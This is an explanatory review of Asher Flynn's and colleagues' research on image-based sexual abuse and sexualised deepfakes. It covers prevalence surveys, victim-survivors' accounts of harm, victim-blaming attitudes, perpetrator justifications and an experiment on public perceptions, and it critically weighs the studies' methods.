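# Asher Flynn on victim-survivor harms, help-seeking and victim-blaming in image-based abuse

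## Image-based sexual abuse and the studies behind Flynn's findings

Image-based sexual abuse is taking, creating or sharing nude or sexual images of a person without their consent, or threatening to share them. Asher Flynn, a criminologist at Monash University in Melbourne, has studied it for about a decade, first with ordinary photographs and videos and later with images that perpetrators fabricate using AI. Her Monash profile lists her as a chief investigator at the Australian Research Council-funded Centre of Excellence for the Elimination of Violence Against Women, where she leads the work on violence that uses technology. Her research also covers online harassment between colleagues, according to Monash University's *A decade of digital harm* (2026).

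Flynn did almost all of this research with others. Nicola Henry led the first Australian project, from 2015 to 2017, and the larger one that followed in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. *Shattering Lives and Myths*, the second project's UK report by McGlynn, Rackley and Johnson, lists seven researchers working with Henry, including Flynn. The team ran a survey and held 75 interviews with victim-survivors (people who have experienced the abuse, whether or not they reported it) and 41 with stakeholders. The project's book, *Image-based Sexual Abuse*, draws on the survey and the interviews. Flynn now leads a project on sexualised deepfakes, from 2023 to 2027, with Anastasia Powell, Asia Eaton and Adrian Scott. She has also advised Australia's online-safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, and sits on a women's safety board at Meta. These roles are relevant context for her recommendations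 to governments and platforms.

### What the term covers

Each of the three behaviours is abuse by itself. Someone who secretly films a partner commits it even if they never show anyone the video, as does someone who threatens to post a picture but never does. Consent to one step is not consent to the next, so a recipient who passes on a photograph without permission commits the abuse even if the person in it posed for it or sent it willingly. Powell, Scott and colleagues, in *A multi-country study of image-based sexual abuse*, include "upskirting" (photographing up someone's skirt), covert filming of sex, and digitally altering a person's face or body to make a sexual image.

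Image-based sexual abuse is popularly called "revenge porn". Flynn explained why she avoids that term in *Season 3* (2017) of The Scarlet Letter, a podcast from Monash's law faculty. (Monash gives the year as 2017, but the conversation mentions an award from 2018, so it must be later.) Revenge is only one motive, she said, and the phrase leaves out blackmail, control, sexual gratification and money. It also suggests only the sharing of an image, when taking it may itself be abuse. "Porn" suggests commercial pornography, which in Flynn's view plays down the harm and hints that the person in the picture was somehow complicit. She also objected that the phrase draws attention away from what the perpetrator did and towards the picture's content. *Not Just ‘Revenge Pornography’* (Henry, Powell and Flynn, 2017) had already criticised the term in its title, though it used the shorter "image-based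 abuse" for the same thing.

Later research supports the point about motive. In *Sexualized Deepfake Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2025) asked victims and perpetrators why the abuse had happened. Four of 15 victims described extortion by someone they had met online, and several perpetrators talked about curiosity or impressing their friends. Participants mentioned revenge only in cases that followed a break-up or a romantic rejection.

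Altered images are harder than real ones to fit into a single definition. They can be made from an ordinary photograph, so someone who has never been undressed or had sex in front of a camera can be a target. A "nudify" app, for instance, turns a picture of a clothed person into a fake nude. Flynn, Eaton and colleagues (2026), in *There is nothing fake about the harm*, note that convincing manipulation once took several source images, specialist software and considerable skill, whereas current tools need one photograph and a few minutes.

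Flynn and her co-authors still class both kinds as image-based sexual abuse. In *Deepfakes and Digitally Altered Imagery Abuse*, Flynn, Powell and colleagues (2022) call the altered kind an emerging form of it. In both, someone makes an image, shares it or threatens to share it without consent. There is also a legal reason to group them, because some laws have assumed that a photoshopped picture does less damage. Flynn criticised such laws on the podcast, and England and Wales kept deepfakes out of their image-abuse laws on roughly that ground until 2023. McGlynn and Toparlak (2024) object to the word "fake" because it implies a contrast with "real" that does not fit how women experience the images.

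The 2024 interviews give this position some practical support, because they include cases that would be hard to classify under a definition that required researchers to sort images into "real" and "fake". One perpetrator described editing real sexual images of a woman to make them look worse. One victim found an account in her name that mixed her own pictures with images of her face on another woman's naked body.

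Sexualised deepfake abuse is the narrower term for abuse involving altered images. It means creating, sharing, or threatening to create or share an image or video altered with AI or other digital tools to show a real person nude or in a sexual way without consent. Eaton, Flynn and others (2025) distinguish it from other AI-made sexual imagery by its likeness to a specific person and the absence of consent. Flynn's recent papers treat it as "expanded, but distinct", and the 2026 paper adds the burden of proving that the picture is false, which does not arise with real images.

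The scoping review *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* found that studies often count deepfakes together with other image-based abuse, so nobody can tell how common deepfakes are. The 2019 survey largely avoids this problem because the researchers also analysed altered images separately.

### The 2019 survey

For the larger of the two datasets, the team contracted Qualtrics, a survey company, to recruit 6,109 people aged 16 to 64: 2,054 in Australia, 2,028 in the UK and 2,027 in New Zealand. (A 2024 opinion piece for 360info by Flynn, Powell, Eaton and Scott mistakenly gives the upper age as 84; the research papers give 64.) Respondents came from a non-probability panel, a pool of paid volunteers who answer surveys. Quotas matched them to census figures on age and gender, but they were still not a random sample.

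The researchers listed ten kinds of image and asked, for each, whether anyone had taken or created it, shared it, or threatened to share it without the respondent's consent since the respondent turned 16. They counted respondents as victims if they answered "yes" to at least one of these 30 questions, and 37.7% did so. Powell and colleagues break the answers down as follows.

| Experienced since age 16 | Women | Men | All |
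|---|---|---|---|
| Image taken or created | 32.9% | 33.5% | 33.2% |
| Image shared | 18.0% | 24.1% | 20.9% |
| Threat to share | 16.9% | 20.6% | 18.7% |
| Any of the three | 38.1% | 37.4% | 37.7% |
| All three | 11.4% | 17.1% | 14.1% |

These rates are high. A 2020 meta-analysis by Patel and Roesch, which Powell and colleagues cite, pooled three earlier studies and found rates of 17.6% for taking, 8.8% for sharing and 7.2% for threats, around half the 2019 rates or less. Part of the gap is probably due to asking 30 specific questions, which help respondents remember incidents and cover a wide range of abuse. The panel's make-up explains little of the gap, at least on the traits the researchers measured. Respondents who needed help with daily movement or communication reported a lot of abuse, and they made up 22.2% of the sample, against census disability rates of 14% to 18%. But weighting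 them down to the census level only lowers the total from 37.7% to about 36%. The quotas can't be used to determine whether people who join online panels also lead riskier lives online than people who don't.

Self-reports also miss some abuse, because people can only report what they know about. Some images circulate in closed groups without the person in them ever finding out.

The survey followed up one from 2016, in which Henry, Powell and Flynn questioned almost 4,300 Australians aged 16 to 49 and found that about 23% had experienced the abuse. By 2019 the Australian figure was 35.2%. Powell, Scott and colleagues (2020), in *Image-based sexual abuse*, concluded that the problem had grown, with sharing and threats almost doubling. Differences in who answered might explain the rise, but the change in age range does not, because older people report less abuse and extending the sample to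 age 64 should have lowered the rate.

### Altered images in the survey

The most quoted figure from this dataset is the 14.1% of respondents who said that someone had created, shared or threatened to share a digitally altered image showing them in a sexualised way. It is easy to confuse with the share who had experienced all three behaviours with any kind of image, which is coincidentally also 14.1% (bottom row of the table).

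The 14.1% covers any digital alteration, including work in Photoshop, and the respondents answered in 2019, before nudify apps were widespread, so it should not be read as the rate of AI deepfakes. It is also the highest victimisation rate that Flynn and colleagues' 2026 paper gives for studies of adults; the lowest is 1.8%. The studies of teenagers they cite vary even more, with one finding a rate of 6% among Americans aged 13 to 20 and another 36.3% among 13- to 17-year-olds. Differences in how the question is worded and who is asked must explain much of the variation. Henry, Beard and Given (2026), in *‘It’s still abuse’*, provide more recent data on attitudes from a survey of 7,231 people in Australia, the UK and the US.

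### Who was most affected

In the 2019 survey, 59.3% of people who needed daily assistance with movement or communication had experienced some form of the abuse, compared with 31.6% of people who did not need it. This was the widest demographic gap in the survey. The rate was 56.4% among lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents and 35.4% among heterosexual respondents. The gap by ethnicity was smaller, with rates of 41.1% among Indigenous, Black, Asian and other minority respondents and 36.5% among white respondents. Victims were younger on average (35 compared with 41), and in the 2020 report people in their twenties were the most affected.

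Women and men reported the abuse at nearly the same rate. Men were somewhat more likely to have had an image shared or to have faced a threat, though Powell and colleagues describe those differences as very small. The gender difference was clearer among perpetrators. Of the victims who answered the follow-up questions, 61.1% named a male perpetrator and 34.6% a female one. Around six in ten named a current or former partner, and only about one in ten a stranger or someone they could not identify. The researchers left transgender and non-binary people out of the analysis because only 53 took part, too few to compare.

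Powell and colleagues also ran a regression, a statistical model that estimates how each trait relates to abuse while holding the others constant. People who needed assistance had 2.6 times the odds of abuse, and lesbian, gay or bisexual people had 1.6 times the odds, while ethnicity no longer predicted abuse. The paper describes the model as predicting any experience of abuse, which 37.7% of the sample had. But the reported accuracy (98.1% correct for non-victims, 56.1% for victims, 92.1% overall) is only possible if about 14% of the sample were counted as victims. Most likely the model predicts having experienced all three behaviours, so the ratios would describe the most heavily targeted people and not victims in general. This problem does not affect the plain percentages.

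For altered images, the 2022 paper found much the same groups over-represented: people with assistance needs, lesbian, gay and bisexual people, young people, and also men. Racial minorities were over-represented only among perpetrators. The 360info piece lists Indigenous Australians among the most victimised and leaves out men, which does not fit well with the paper's abstract.

The 2022 paper also describes this abuse as involving poly-victimisation, in which the same person experiences several forms of abuse from one or many perpetrators. In the wider survey, 59.4% of respondents who described their most significant experience said the same perpetrator had done something else to them too, most often sending unwanted messages (28.2%) or committing further image-based sexual abuse (20.8%). Only about 957 of the 2,306 people who had reported abuse answered the questions about their most significant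 experience, so all findings from those questions call for caution.

### The 2024 interviews

Yes-or-no survey answers give little detail about how the abuse unfolds, and this survey predates current AI tools. The second dataset partly addresses these limitations. In June 2024, Flynn's team interviewed 25 Australian adults about sexualised deepfake abuse, including 15 victims and 10 perpetrators. This was the first known study to interview both groups.

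Perpetrators are hard to find, so the researchers used a recruitment company, which invited people in its database who had agreed to be contacted for research. Nobody knows how many invitations went out. Thirty-three people said they qualified, and 25 took part for a small payment. The interviews ran over Zoom with the camera off and lasted 48 minutes on average. Where possible, the interviewer was the same gender as the participant, because in the team's earlier work male perpetrators had told male interviewers more.

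Eleven of the victims were women and four were men, aged 18 to 49. Eight of the perpetrators were men and two were women, aged 22 to 53. The team asked about the three behaviours in the survey and a fourth, threatening to create an image. Nudify apps make that threat easy to make and carry out. Nine victims had experienced creation, eight sharing, eight a threat to create and seven a threat to share, an average of about two behaviours per victim. All ten perpetrators had both made and shared images, and seven admitted to abusing real images as well.

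Interviews like these can show what happens, in what order, and how the people involved explain it, but not how often it happens. A count such as "four of 15 victims" describes only those 15 people. The sample includes no transgender or non-binary people and only a handful of cases between partners or ex-partners, which Flynn and colleagues attribute to recruitment and do not take as a sign that such cases are rare. Participants described their own conduct or experience, with no outside check. The Australian parliament was also debating a federal law against sharing sexual deepfakes at about that time, which may have made some perpetrators reluctant to talk.

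The 2025 paper on motives and the 2026 paper on harm both draw on these interviews with 25 people, so where their findings agree, they don't independently confirm each other.

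## Harms reported by victim-survivors of real and fake images

The most detailed evidence on harm comes from the project's 75 interviews with victim-survivors, 25 each in the UK, Australia and New Zealand, held between November 2017 and July 2018. Only a very small number of interviewees described altered images. In *‘It’s Torture for the Soul’* (McGlynn, Johnson and colleagues, 2020), Flynn and six co-authors analysed what interviewees said about the effects of the abuse.

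The researchers recruited 75 interviewees through paid Facebook advertisements, private Facebook groups, Twitter, word of mouth and support organisations. They asked open questions, and two groups of team members separately sorted the transcripts into themes before agreeing on a joint list. Of the interviewees, 67 were women, 51 were under 30 and 61 were white. Just under a third had experienced the abuse alongside domestic abuse, which makes it hard to tell how much of their distress came from the images alone. People who volunteer for a study like this have probably suffered more than the average victim, so the interviews can show what the harm is like but can't establish how common it is.

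### Five kinds of harm

McGlynn and colleagues group what they heard under five headings: social rupture, constancy, existential threat, isolation and constrained liberty.

*Social rupture* is a break that divides a person's life into before and after. Anna, whose videos ended up on pornography websites, said she was nowhere near the person she once was. She changed her hair colour and put on weight so that people would not recognise her.

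*Constancy* means the harm does not end, because the images stay available and each new viewing repeats the abuse. Maya said there would never be a day in her life when all the images of her could be deleted.

*Existential threat* is the fear of what may happen next, and it can be severe even if the perpetrator never shares anything. Louise took an overdose after someone threatened to send out sexual images of her. When the team interviewed her, she still did not know whether they would.

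*Isolation* covers withdrawal from friends, family and the internet. Faith cut herself off from everyone and stayed in her room because she "couldn't face the world".

*Constrained liberty* refers to what people stop doing to feel safe. Clara dressed herself and her daughters in extra layers before they went out, although she thought the chance of further abuse was probably small.

The UK report that McGlynn and colleagues published a year earlier had only three of these themes: social rupture, constancy and isolation. Neither publication gives the number of people who described each one. In the article, "most" interviewees described constancy and "a significant number, though not all" described social rupture, so it would be wrong to call social rupture the typical result.

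The two publications also differ on what makes the harm worse. According to the article, the form and context of the abuse did not determine how bad the harm was, and people abused by a partner described much the same harms as people abused by a stranger. In the UK report, most of those who experienced social rupture had faced several forms of abuse, had seen their images circulate widely online, or had suffered at work. Both can be true if the number of people who see an image matters more than who took it or how, but without counts this is only a plausible reading.

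### What a list of diagnoses leaves out

Earlier research mostly described the harm in clinical terms. McGlynn and colleagues discuss one example, a 2017 study by Samantha Bates of 18 survivors in the US and Canada, which reported post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety, depression, suicidal thoughts and heavy drinking. McGlynn and colleagues accept that clinical measures help persuade governments that the harm is real and worth funding services for, and some of their own interviewees had a PTSD diagnosis.

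Their first objection to relying on diagnoses alone is that much of the harm is not a symptom. A clinical checklist does not cover Anna's change of appearance, or Georgia's shame at the idea of her parents knowing she was "a sexual being". People whose experience does not match the expected symptoms may get less help, and may lack the words to explain what is wrong.

The second objection is that a diagnosis places the problem within the victim. Amara, a woman of colour, received racist and misogynistic abuse from people who told her she had asked for it. Treatment might ease her distress, but it does nothing about the people who caused part of the harm.

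The broader account also has drawbacks. Researchers can score depression on a standard scale and compare groups, but nobody has yet developed a survey measure of "social rupture". McGlynn and colleagues also warn that their own list could become a new set of expectations about how a victim should feel.

### Psychological, social and economic effects

Interviewees repeatedly described fear and loss of sleep. Stephen, who had faced threats, used to sleep eight hours a night. By the time of the interview, he rarely managed two hours without getting up to check his phone, and he said the panic was not fading. Others described shame, disgust with themselves, and images that kept coming back into their heads. Culture Reframed's *Outcomes of image-based sexual abuse among young people* summarises a systematic review of victims aged 10 to 24, which also found severe distress. The reviewers found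 only 12 eligible studies from 2010 to 2024, so research on young victims is still limited.

The social effects came partly from other people's reactions. Heather said she had nobody to turn to because everyone had turned against her. Several women stopped trusting men in general. Many interviewees closed their social media accounts or used them much less. Lucy gave up most of her online presence because she was afraid people who had seen the pictures would contact her. Exposure also put some interviewees in physical danger. Tia believed it increased her risk of so-called honour-based violence.

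Evidence on work, study and money is weaker. Stephen said that checking his phone constantly had damaged his work. Other interviewees learned that colleagues had seen their images, or faced demands for money, as did some victims in the 2024 interviews. People who leave social media can also lose professional contacts. The systematic review covers effects on education and jobs as well as on mental health. None of these sources gives an average loss of income or the share of victims who left a job or course, so any figure for the economic cost of the abuse would be a guess.

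### Whether a fake image does less harm

In their UK report, McGlynn and colleagues conclude that the harm of fake images is "just as significant" as that of real ones, because an untrained viewer cannot tell them apart. Sarah's experience, described in the report, shows what is missing from the argument that fakes are less serious because the body is not the victim's and the event never took place. Someone emailed her to ask whether she was sure she wanted certain pictures online. She found hardcore pornography with her face edited into it, posted under her real name next to her Facebook profile picture.

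Most of the five harms fit that conclusion. Maya's despair of ever deleting the images, Louise's fear of what someone might send, and Faith's withdrawal all depend on what other people might see and believe, so a convincing fake can cause each of them.

Secret filming intrudes on a victim in a way that making a fake from a public profile photo does not. Katherine discovered that her partner had been photographing her throughout their relationship, including as she came out of the shower and during sex, and the thought of him taking the pictures made her feel sick. But she had also believed she was safe from threats because, as far as she knew, no sexual images of her existed. Having no such images no longer protects anyone, because nudify apps can make them from ordinary photos.

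A victim of a fake image can deny that it is real, but then has to persuade an employer or a parent that it is false.

Researchers still don't know how the average harm from fake images compares with that from real ones. The 75 interviews included too few altered images for a comparison, so "just as significant" is an inference from how convincing fakes look. All 15 victims in the 2024 interviews had experienced deepfake abuse, so there was no comparison group. The two kinds of abuse also overlap, since most of the perpetrators in those interviews had abused real images too. In their 2025 paper, which deals mainly with behaviours and motives, Flynn and colleagues acknowledge a "dearth" of research on how deepfakes affect victims. The evidence is good enough to show that fakes can cause harm. To show that they do equal harm, researchers would need to ask victims of each kind the same questions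 and take other abuse into account.

### The 2026 RMIT survey

Nicola Henry of RMIT University led a newer survey on AI-generated images, covering more than 7,200 adults in Australia, the UK and the US. It appeared in the *International Journal of Human–Computer Interaction*. According to Xinhua's *1 in 15 adults experience AI-generated image-based abuse* (2026), 7% had experienced such abuse since turning 18, and almost 87% of those people reported at least one effect on their health and wellbeing, relationships, work or finances.

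The 7% is about half the 14.1% that the 2019 survey found for altered images, but the difference does not show that the abuse has declined. The 2019 survey asked about any digital alteration, counted experiences from age 16, and included New Zealand instead of the US. The new data may also be older than the publication date suggests, because the project's web page, RMIT University's *AI-generated image-based sexual abuse*, dates the work to 2024.

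The 87% includes anyone who reported at least one effect, whether a lost job or a strained friendship. There is no matching figure for real images, so the 87% cannot be used to determine whether fake images do less harm.

Google funded the research, according to The Queenslander's *AI technology concerns grow with new study into image abuse* (2026), and the project page lists Google's Trust & Safety Research team as a collaborator. The 2025 paper by Flynn and colleagues calls for regulation of searches and advertisements for deepfake tools, which would affect Google directly. Henry's conclusion that technology companies should do more to prevent the abuse does not obviously favour the funder, but anyone citing the figures should still mention the connection.

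About 13% of the victims in the RMIT survey reported no effect, and some victims of image-based sexual abuse report only annoyance. Flynn's team found that victims in the 2024 interviews sometimes played down the harm as a way of coping, so victims who give mild answers can have had a worse experience than they report. Mild answers can also be accurate, and researchers who treated them all as denial could never learn from a victim's answer that the victim was fine.

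McGlynn and colleagues avoid the problem by separating the wrong, which is the abuse itself, from the harm that follows. Someone who is merely annoyed has still been wronged. A law built on this distinction would not require victims to prove that they suffered or to react in the way a court expects.

### Why men report more AI-image abuse

In the RMIT survey, 10.2% of men and 3.8% of women reported AI-generated image-based abuse. This seems to conflict with how Flynn and others describe the problem. Flynn and colleagues say technology-facilitated sexual violence, a wider category that also includes online sexual harassment, is gendered "in both its nature and impacts". They cite research in which women experienced it more often than men. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, says non-consensual AI-generated intimate imagery overwhelmingly targets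 women and girls.

Two other surveys found a pattern similar to the RMIT result. Men were over-represented among victims of altered images in the 2019 survey. They also reported more abuse involving synthetic images in a ten-country survey, according to the Google Research publications page of Rebecca Umbach, one of the researchers. Only 2.2% of respondents in that survey reported such abuse. The AI safety report cites this figure but does not highlight the gender pattern.

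A 2026 study of Australians aged 16 to 18 similarly found that girls experienced more online sexual victimisation overall, but boys were more likely to be targeted when AI was involved, according to Xinhua's *Australian teens more likely to disclose online sexual harm to AI chatbots* (2026). Xinhua's wording doesn't make clear whether more boys than girls faced AI-related abuse or whether AI featured in a larger share of the boys' cases.

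Part of the conflict arises because surveys count people, while studies of online content count images. A famous actress can appear in thousands of deepfakes, but she is one person and is unlikely to be surveyed. Flynn and colleagues cite Sophie Maddocks's 2020 study of sexual deepfakes on Twitter, which found that they disproportionately showed women. This finding can be true even if more men than women say they have been victims.

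Women in the RMIT survey reported worse reactions than men, including fear for their safety and effects on their mental and physical health. If the sample was evenly split between men and women, this comparison is based on roughly 140 women and 370 men. McGlynn and colleagues suggest that women may volunteer for interviews more often because the abuse harms them more, which would help to explain why 67 of their 75 interviewees were women. But greater harm to women cannot explain why more men than women report the abuse.

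The context of the abuse helps explain why women suffer more. Women described insults and shame that reflect a sexual double standard, in which people judge women more harshly than men for the same sexual behaviour. In the UK interviews, everyone who was in a relationship with the perpetrator at the time of the abuse was a woman, and many of them described a wider pattern of domestic abuse in which the images were another means of control.

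Context may also affect whether victims find out about the abuse. A blackmailer has to tell the victim that an image exists, whereas someone who posts a fake in a closed group has good reason not to. If blackmail makes up a larger share of the abuse of men than of women, men will know about more of the abuse they experience. Nobody has measured this difference in awareness, but for it to explain the whole gap, women would have to be unaware of more than six in ten cases while men knew about all of theirs.

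Sampling could also explain the pattern. When an experience is rare, a few careless or joking answers can distort the results, and if men gave more of them, the men's rate would rise. ICMEC Australia, a child-protection organisation, describes the sample of 1,894 in its teenage study, *AI- and non-AI online child sexual victimisation, disclosures and help seeking*, as nationally representative, which partly addresses this concern. A representative sample doesn't prevent joke answers, but the pattern recurs across several surveys, so it is less likely to come from one odd sample.

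On current evidence, "gendered" fairly describes who commits the abuse and how badly it affects people. It does not describe who reports AI-image abuse among adults, since more men than women do. Researchers also know less about how the abuse affects men, because only six of the 75 interviewees in the earlier study and four of the 15 victims in the 2024 interviews were men.

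## Who blames victims, and why

Some of the distress that victim-survivors described came from being told the abuse was their own fault. In *Victim-Blaming and Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2023), Flynn, Cama and colleagues used the 2019 survey of 6,109 people to find out how common that view is and who holds it.

### How the researchers measured blame

Respondents rated 18 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The researchers modelled the statements on older questionnaires about rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse rape or blame its victims. Six statements are about blame, such as that a person who sends someone a nude image is "at least partly responsible if the image ends up online". The other twelve are about harm minimisation, or treating the abuse as trivial or even flattering. An example is that women "should be flattered" if a partner shows nude images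 of them to close friends.

A respondent's blame score is the average of their six blame answers. The researchers counted everyone with a score of 5 ("slightly agree") or more as holding victim-blaming attitudes. For example, a hypothetical respondent who answered 6, 5, 5, 3, 6 and 5 would score exactly 5 and be counted. If they had answered 4 in place of one of the 5s, they would have scored 4.83 and not been counted.

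The average blame score was 3.79, just on the disagreeing side of the midpoint, and 32.1% of respondents scored 5 or more. Flynn and colleagues call blame "relatively low" and also say that about one in three people held victim-blaming attitudes. The second description is more useful to a victim deciding whom to tell, but both are accurate because opinions varied widely. If the 32.1% averaged 5.5, for example, everyone else would need to average only about 3 for the overall average to be 3.79.

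Harm minimisation was much rarer. The average score was 2.50, and only 6.4% scored 5 or more. So at least a quarter of the sample agreed with blaming victims but did not agree that the abuse was trivial.

In *Responding to 'revenge pornography'*, Henry, Flynn and Powell reported the team's earlier Australian survey of 4,272 people. It found that 49% of men and 32% of women held attitudes that minimised the harm, blamed the victim or excused the perpetrator. These figures combine three attitudes, so comparing them with the 32.1% can't show that blame has fallen.

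### Who scored higher

Flynn and colleagues ran one regression for blame and one for harm minimisation, with the same six characteristics in each. The table shows their results converted to approximate points on the 7-point scale.

| Compared with otherwise similar people | Blame | Harm minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | +0.4 | +0.4 |
| Lesbian, gay or bisexual people, compared with heterosexual people | −0.3 | −0.2 |
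| People 30 years older | +0.8 | no difference |
| People who had experienced ten more forms of abuse | +0.4 | +0.5 |
| People who had committed ten more forms of abuse | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| People with all ten sexual self-image behaviours, compared with none | −0.3 | +0.5 |

Men blame victims more than women do on average, but the gap is modest. It is about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how far scores spread around the average, so many women blame victims more than the average man does.

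Age had the strongest link with blame. Older respondents were more inclined to think that the victim should have known better, though they took the harm as seriously as younger ones did. The researchers suggest that younger people better understand how the abuse happens because they use phones and apps more in their intimate lives. People could also become more judgemental as they age, which a single survey can't rule out. For lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents, the researchers point to evidence that sharing images of one's body is normal among gay men in particular.

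All this leaves most of the disagreement about blame unexplained. The regression accounted for 10.2% of the variation in blame scores and 30.9% of the variation in minimisation scores. Two people of the same age, gender and sexuality, with the same experiences, could still differ a great deal on whether a victim was at fault. (The paper's test statistics imply eight predictors, while its tables list six. The missing two may be for country, but the paper doesn't explain.)

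### Why would victims blame victims?

People who had experienced more forms of abuse blamed victims more, which seems odd. Blame rose by only 0.04 of a point for each of the survey's 30 forms of abuse that a person had experienced. Someone who had experienced one form therefore scored almost the same as someone who had experienced none, so the finding mainly concerns people who reported many.

Flynn and colleagues offer two explanations. Victims may absorb the blame they hear around them and direct it first at themselves, then at others. Or they may hold on to a "just-world belief", the idea that people generally get what they deserve. Believing the abuse followed from a mistake they can avoid repeating is less frightening than thinking it could happen again whatever they do.

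The pattern could also have less psychological explanations. In some groups of friends, sharing nude images is routine, and people in those groups may be more likely both to become victims and to think that anyone who sends a picture should expect it to be shared. Careless answering could also produce the pattern. Agreeing with a statement always raised a respondent's score, so someone who rushed through choosing "yes" and "agree" would look like a frequent victim, a frequent perpetrator and a strong blamer. But that person would also report many sexual self-image behaviours, which were associated with less blame, so carelessness is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

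Self-image behaviours mostly involve making or sending sexual images of oneself, although the researchers also counted some things that people had "experienced". Respondents who reported more of these behaviours blamed victims less but minimised the harm more. The researchers think that people who have never sent a nude find it easy to fault someone who has, while people who have sent many have a motive to believe that a leak would not be so bad. They also acknowledge that people who already think a leak would do little harm may be more willing to make images.

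The survey cannot show whether abuse makes people more inclined to blame victims, because respondents reported their attitudes and experiences at the same time. Powell and colleagues analysed the same survey with attitudes as the predictor and victimisation as the outcome, and also found a link. The direction of the link depends on how the analyst sets up the model. To establish whether abuse changes attitudes, researchers would have to question the same people before and after it happened.

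### What professionals said about double standards

The paper also draws on interviews with 43 people who worked on the problem, including police, lawyers, support workers and internet-safety staff. The interviews took place in 2017 and 2018, 33 in the UK and 10 in New Zealand.

Many of them thought women got more of the blame. Jack, who worked in internet safety in New Zealand, said that someone mugged in the street is seen as the victim of a crime, but a 25-year-old woman whose pictures are used against her after she sent them in a trusted relationship is seen as "stupid". Jemimah, a support worker in England and Wales, said that boys don't get called names for it. Elizabeth, who worked on policy in Scotland, described pressure on women to present themselves sexually: "the culture pushes women towards this and then judges them for doing that".

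Interviewees also suggested why people minimise the harm. Jack noticed that some health professionals and police officers changed their manner as soon as anyone used the word "cyber".

A few of the professionals themselves blamed victims. Charlotte, who worked in criminal justice in New Zealand, said, "Never, ever, ever take a picture you don't want someone else to see". Isla, who worked in criminal justice in Scotland, compared the victim to someone who runs into the road for a laugh and then complains about being hit. This was a minority view, but both worked in the system to which victims report.

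Several interviewees objected to prevention work built on the same idea. Danni, a support worker in New Zealand, likened it to "abstinence" sex education, which tells young people not to have sex instead of teaching them how to do so safely and with consent. Danni thought the prevention work encouraged blame and failed to prevent abuse. Sam, who worked on policy in Scotland, had seen a school make victims stand up in assembly as a warning to other pupils.

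These are first-hand accounts from people who see many cases. But the researchers recruited partly through their professional networks and raised victim-blaming as an interview topic, so the interviews can't show how widespread the double standard is. The survey didn't test it either, because the researchers could not compare how much respondents blamed different kinds of victim.

### Is "don't take the picture" blame or advice?

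Many people who give this advice would deny that they are blaming anyone. A picture can't be leaked if it was never taken, and once it spreads, nobody can reliably delete it. Laws against sharing help only after the damage is done, if the police act at all. So a parent might reasonably tell a teenager not to take the picture while believing that anyone who shared it would be entirely at fault, just as people recommend bicycle locks without excusing thieves. A focus group participant in *Preventing image-based abuse in Australia* (Flynn, Cama and Scott, 2022) drew this distinction about a woman who had sent a nude image. The participant said that sending it was "very risky", but would not call the woman responsible for what the recipient did with it.

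The blame scale is open to the same objection. When the team used it in the earlier Australian survey, four of the six blame statements were about what people should expect, such as that a man who sends a nude image to a partner "can't expect it will remain private". Someone could agree with that as a prediction and still blame the partner for sharing the image. The 32.1% therefore probably includes some people who are cynical about privacy but do not hold victims morally responsible.

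Flynn replies that campaigns built on this advice do more than warn. Her main example is *Megan's Story*, a two-minute video that the Australian program ThinkUKnow made for secondary schools in 2010. A girl sends a nude picture to a boy in her class, and phones beep as it spreads. Girls turn away from her, and the teacher looks at the picture and shakes his head. A voiceover then asks viewers whether they know what happens to their images. Nobody who forwarded the picture faces consequences.

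When the researchers showed the video to their focus groups, participants said it blamed Megan and taught the other pupils to shame her. They preferred *Your Stories*, a 2019 campaign by the eSafety Commissioner, in which friends and colleagues challenge the person sharing the image and victims learn where to report it. *Preventing image-based abuse in Australia* also argues that telling people to abstain does not stop them sending images and ignores how people now conduct their sex lives.

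Flynn is right about *Megan's Story*. The bicycle-lock defence depends on the thief remaining at fault, but everyone in the video treats Megan as the culprit. This study gives less support to Flynn's claim that abstinence messages don't work. The focus groups show what people thought of two videos, but the researchers didn't measure whether anyone sent or shared fewer images afterwards. The critique is also compatible with honest advice about risk, as long as the advice comes before the event and is equally clear about the fault of the person who shares the image.

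### When the victim posed for nothing

Advice to avoid risky pictures doesn't protect people from sexualised deepfakes, which can be made from any ordinary photo. The equivalent warning would be never to appear in a photo that anyone else can get hold of. Few people could follow that, and it would cut them off from much of ordinary life. If blame were only advice about risky pictures, it should largely disappear in deepfake cases.

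Some perpetrators shifted the blame to the victim. In the 2024 interviews, Deon said that up to 20 members of an online group had edited and circulated pictures of another member's ex-girlfriend. They took the pictures from her account on OnlyFans, a site where people sell images, many of them sexual, to subscribers. A couple of members objected, but the group decided the pictures were "fair game" because she had put them online herself. Deon told Flynn and colleagues that "if you don't want something out there, you don't put it out there", and called the woman "more of a catalyst".

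The woman had published images of herself, but she had agreed to sell particular pictures to subscribers, not to let strangers alter them and pass them around. Deon treats one act of publication as consent to everything that follows, a rule that would apply equally to a holiday photo on Facebook.

Other perpetrators did not mention the picture at all. Eugene, who put faked images of his ex-partner on dating apps, said the man "deserved this" for cheating on him. The researchers compare such accounts to "denying the victim", one of five ways of excusing one's own wrongdoing that the criminologists Gresham Sykes and David Matza described in 1957. In Monash University's *New report uncovers perpetrator and victim perspectives on sexualised deepfake abuse*, Flynn said that many participants blamed the victim, claimed the abuse was a joke or denied it outright. The interviews involved ten perpetrators,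 all speaking after the event, so they can't show whether these beliefs led to the abuse or whether the perpetrators adopted them later to feel better about it.

### An experiment on deepfakes and blame

Eaton, Scott and colleagues, including Flynn, tested how the public judges deepfake victims in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. They ran an online experiment in November 2024 with 1,925 adults (637 in the US, 653 in the UK and 635 in Australia). They preregistered it, lodging their plans in advance so that they could not quietly change their predictions to suit the results.

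Each participant saw one of six AI-generated nude images, showing a woman or a man who was Black, East Asian or white. The researchers asked participants to imagine that someone had taken a clothed photo from the person's social media page, "undressed" it with an app and shared the result on the same platform. Participants then rated from 1 to 5 how much the victim was to blame, how responsible the perpetrator was and how much harm the victim suffered, separately for creating and sharing the image. One blame item was almost exactly Deon's argument that by posting the photo, the person "gave up the right to whether it gets made into a deepfake". These scores can't be compared directly with those from 2019 because the scale and the questions were different.

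Participants thought that female victims suffered slightly more than male victims, with average harm scores of 4.17 and 4.04 for creation. Male participants saw less harm than female participants did (3.98 against 4.23 for creation) and held perpetrators a little less responsible.

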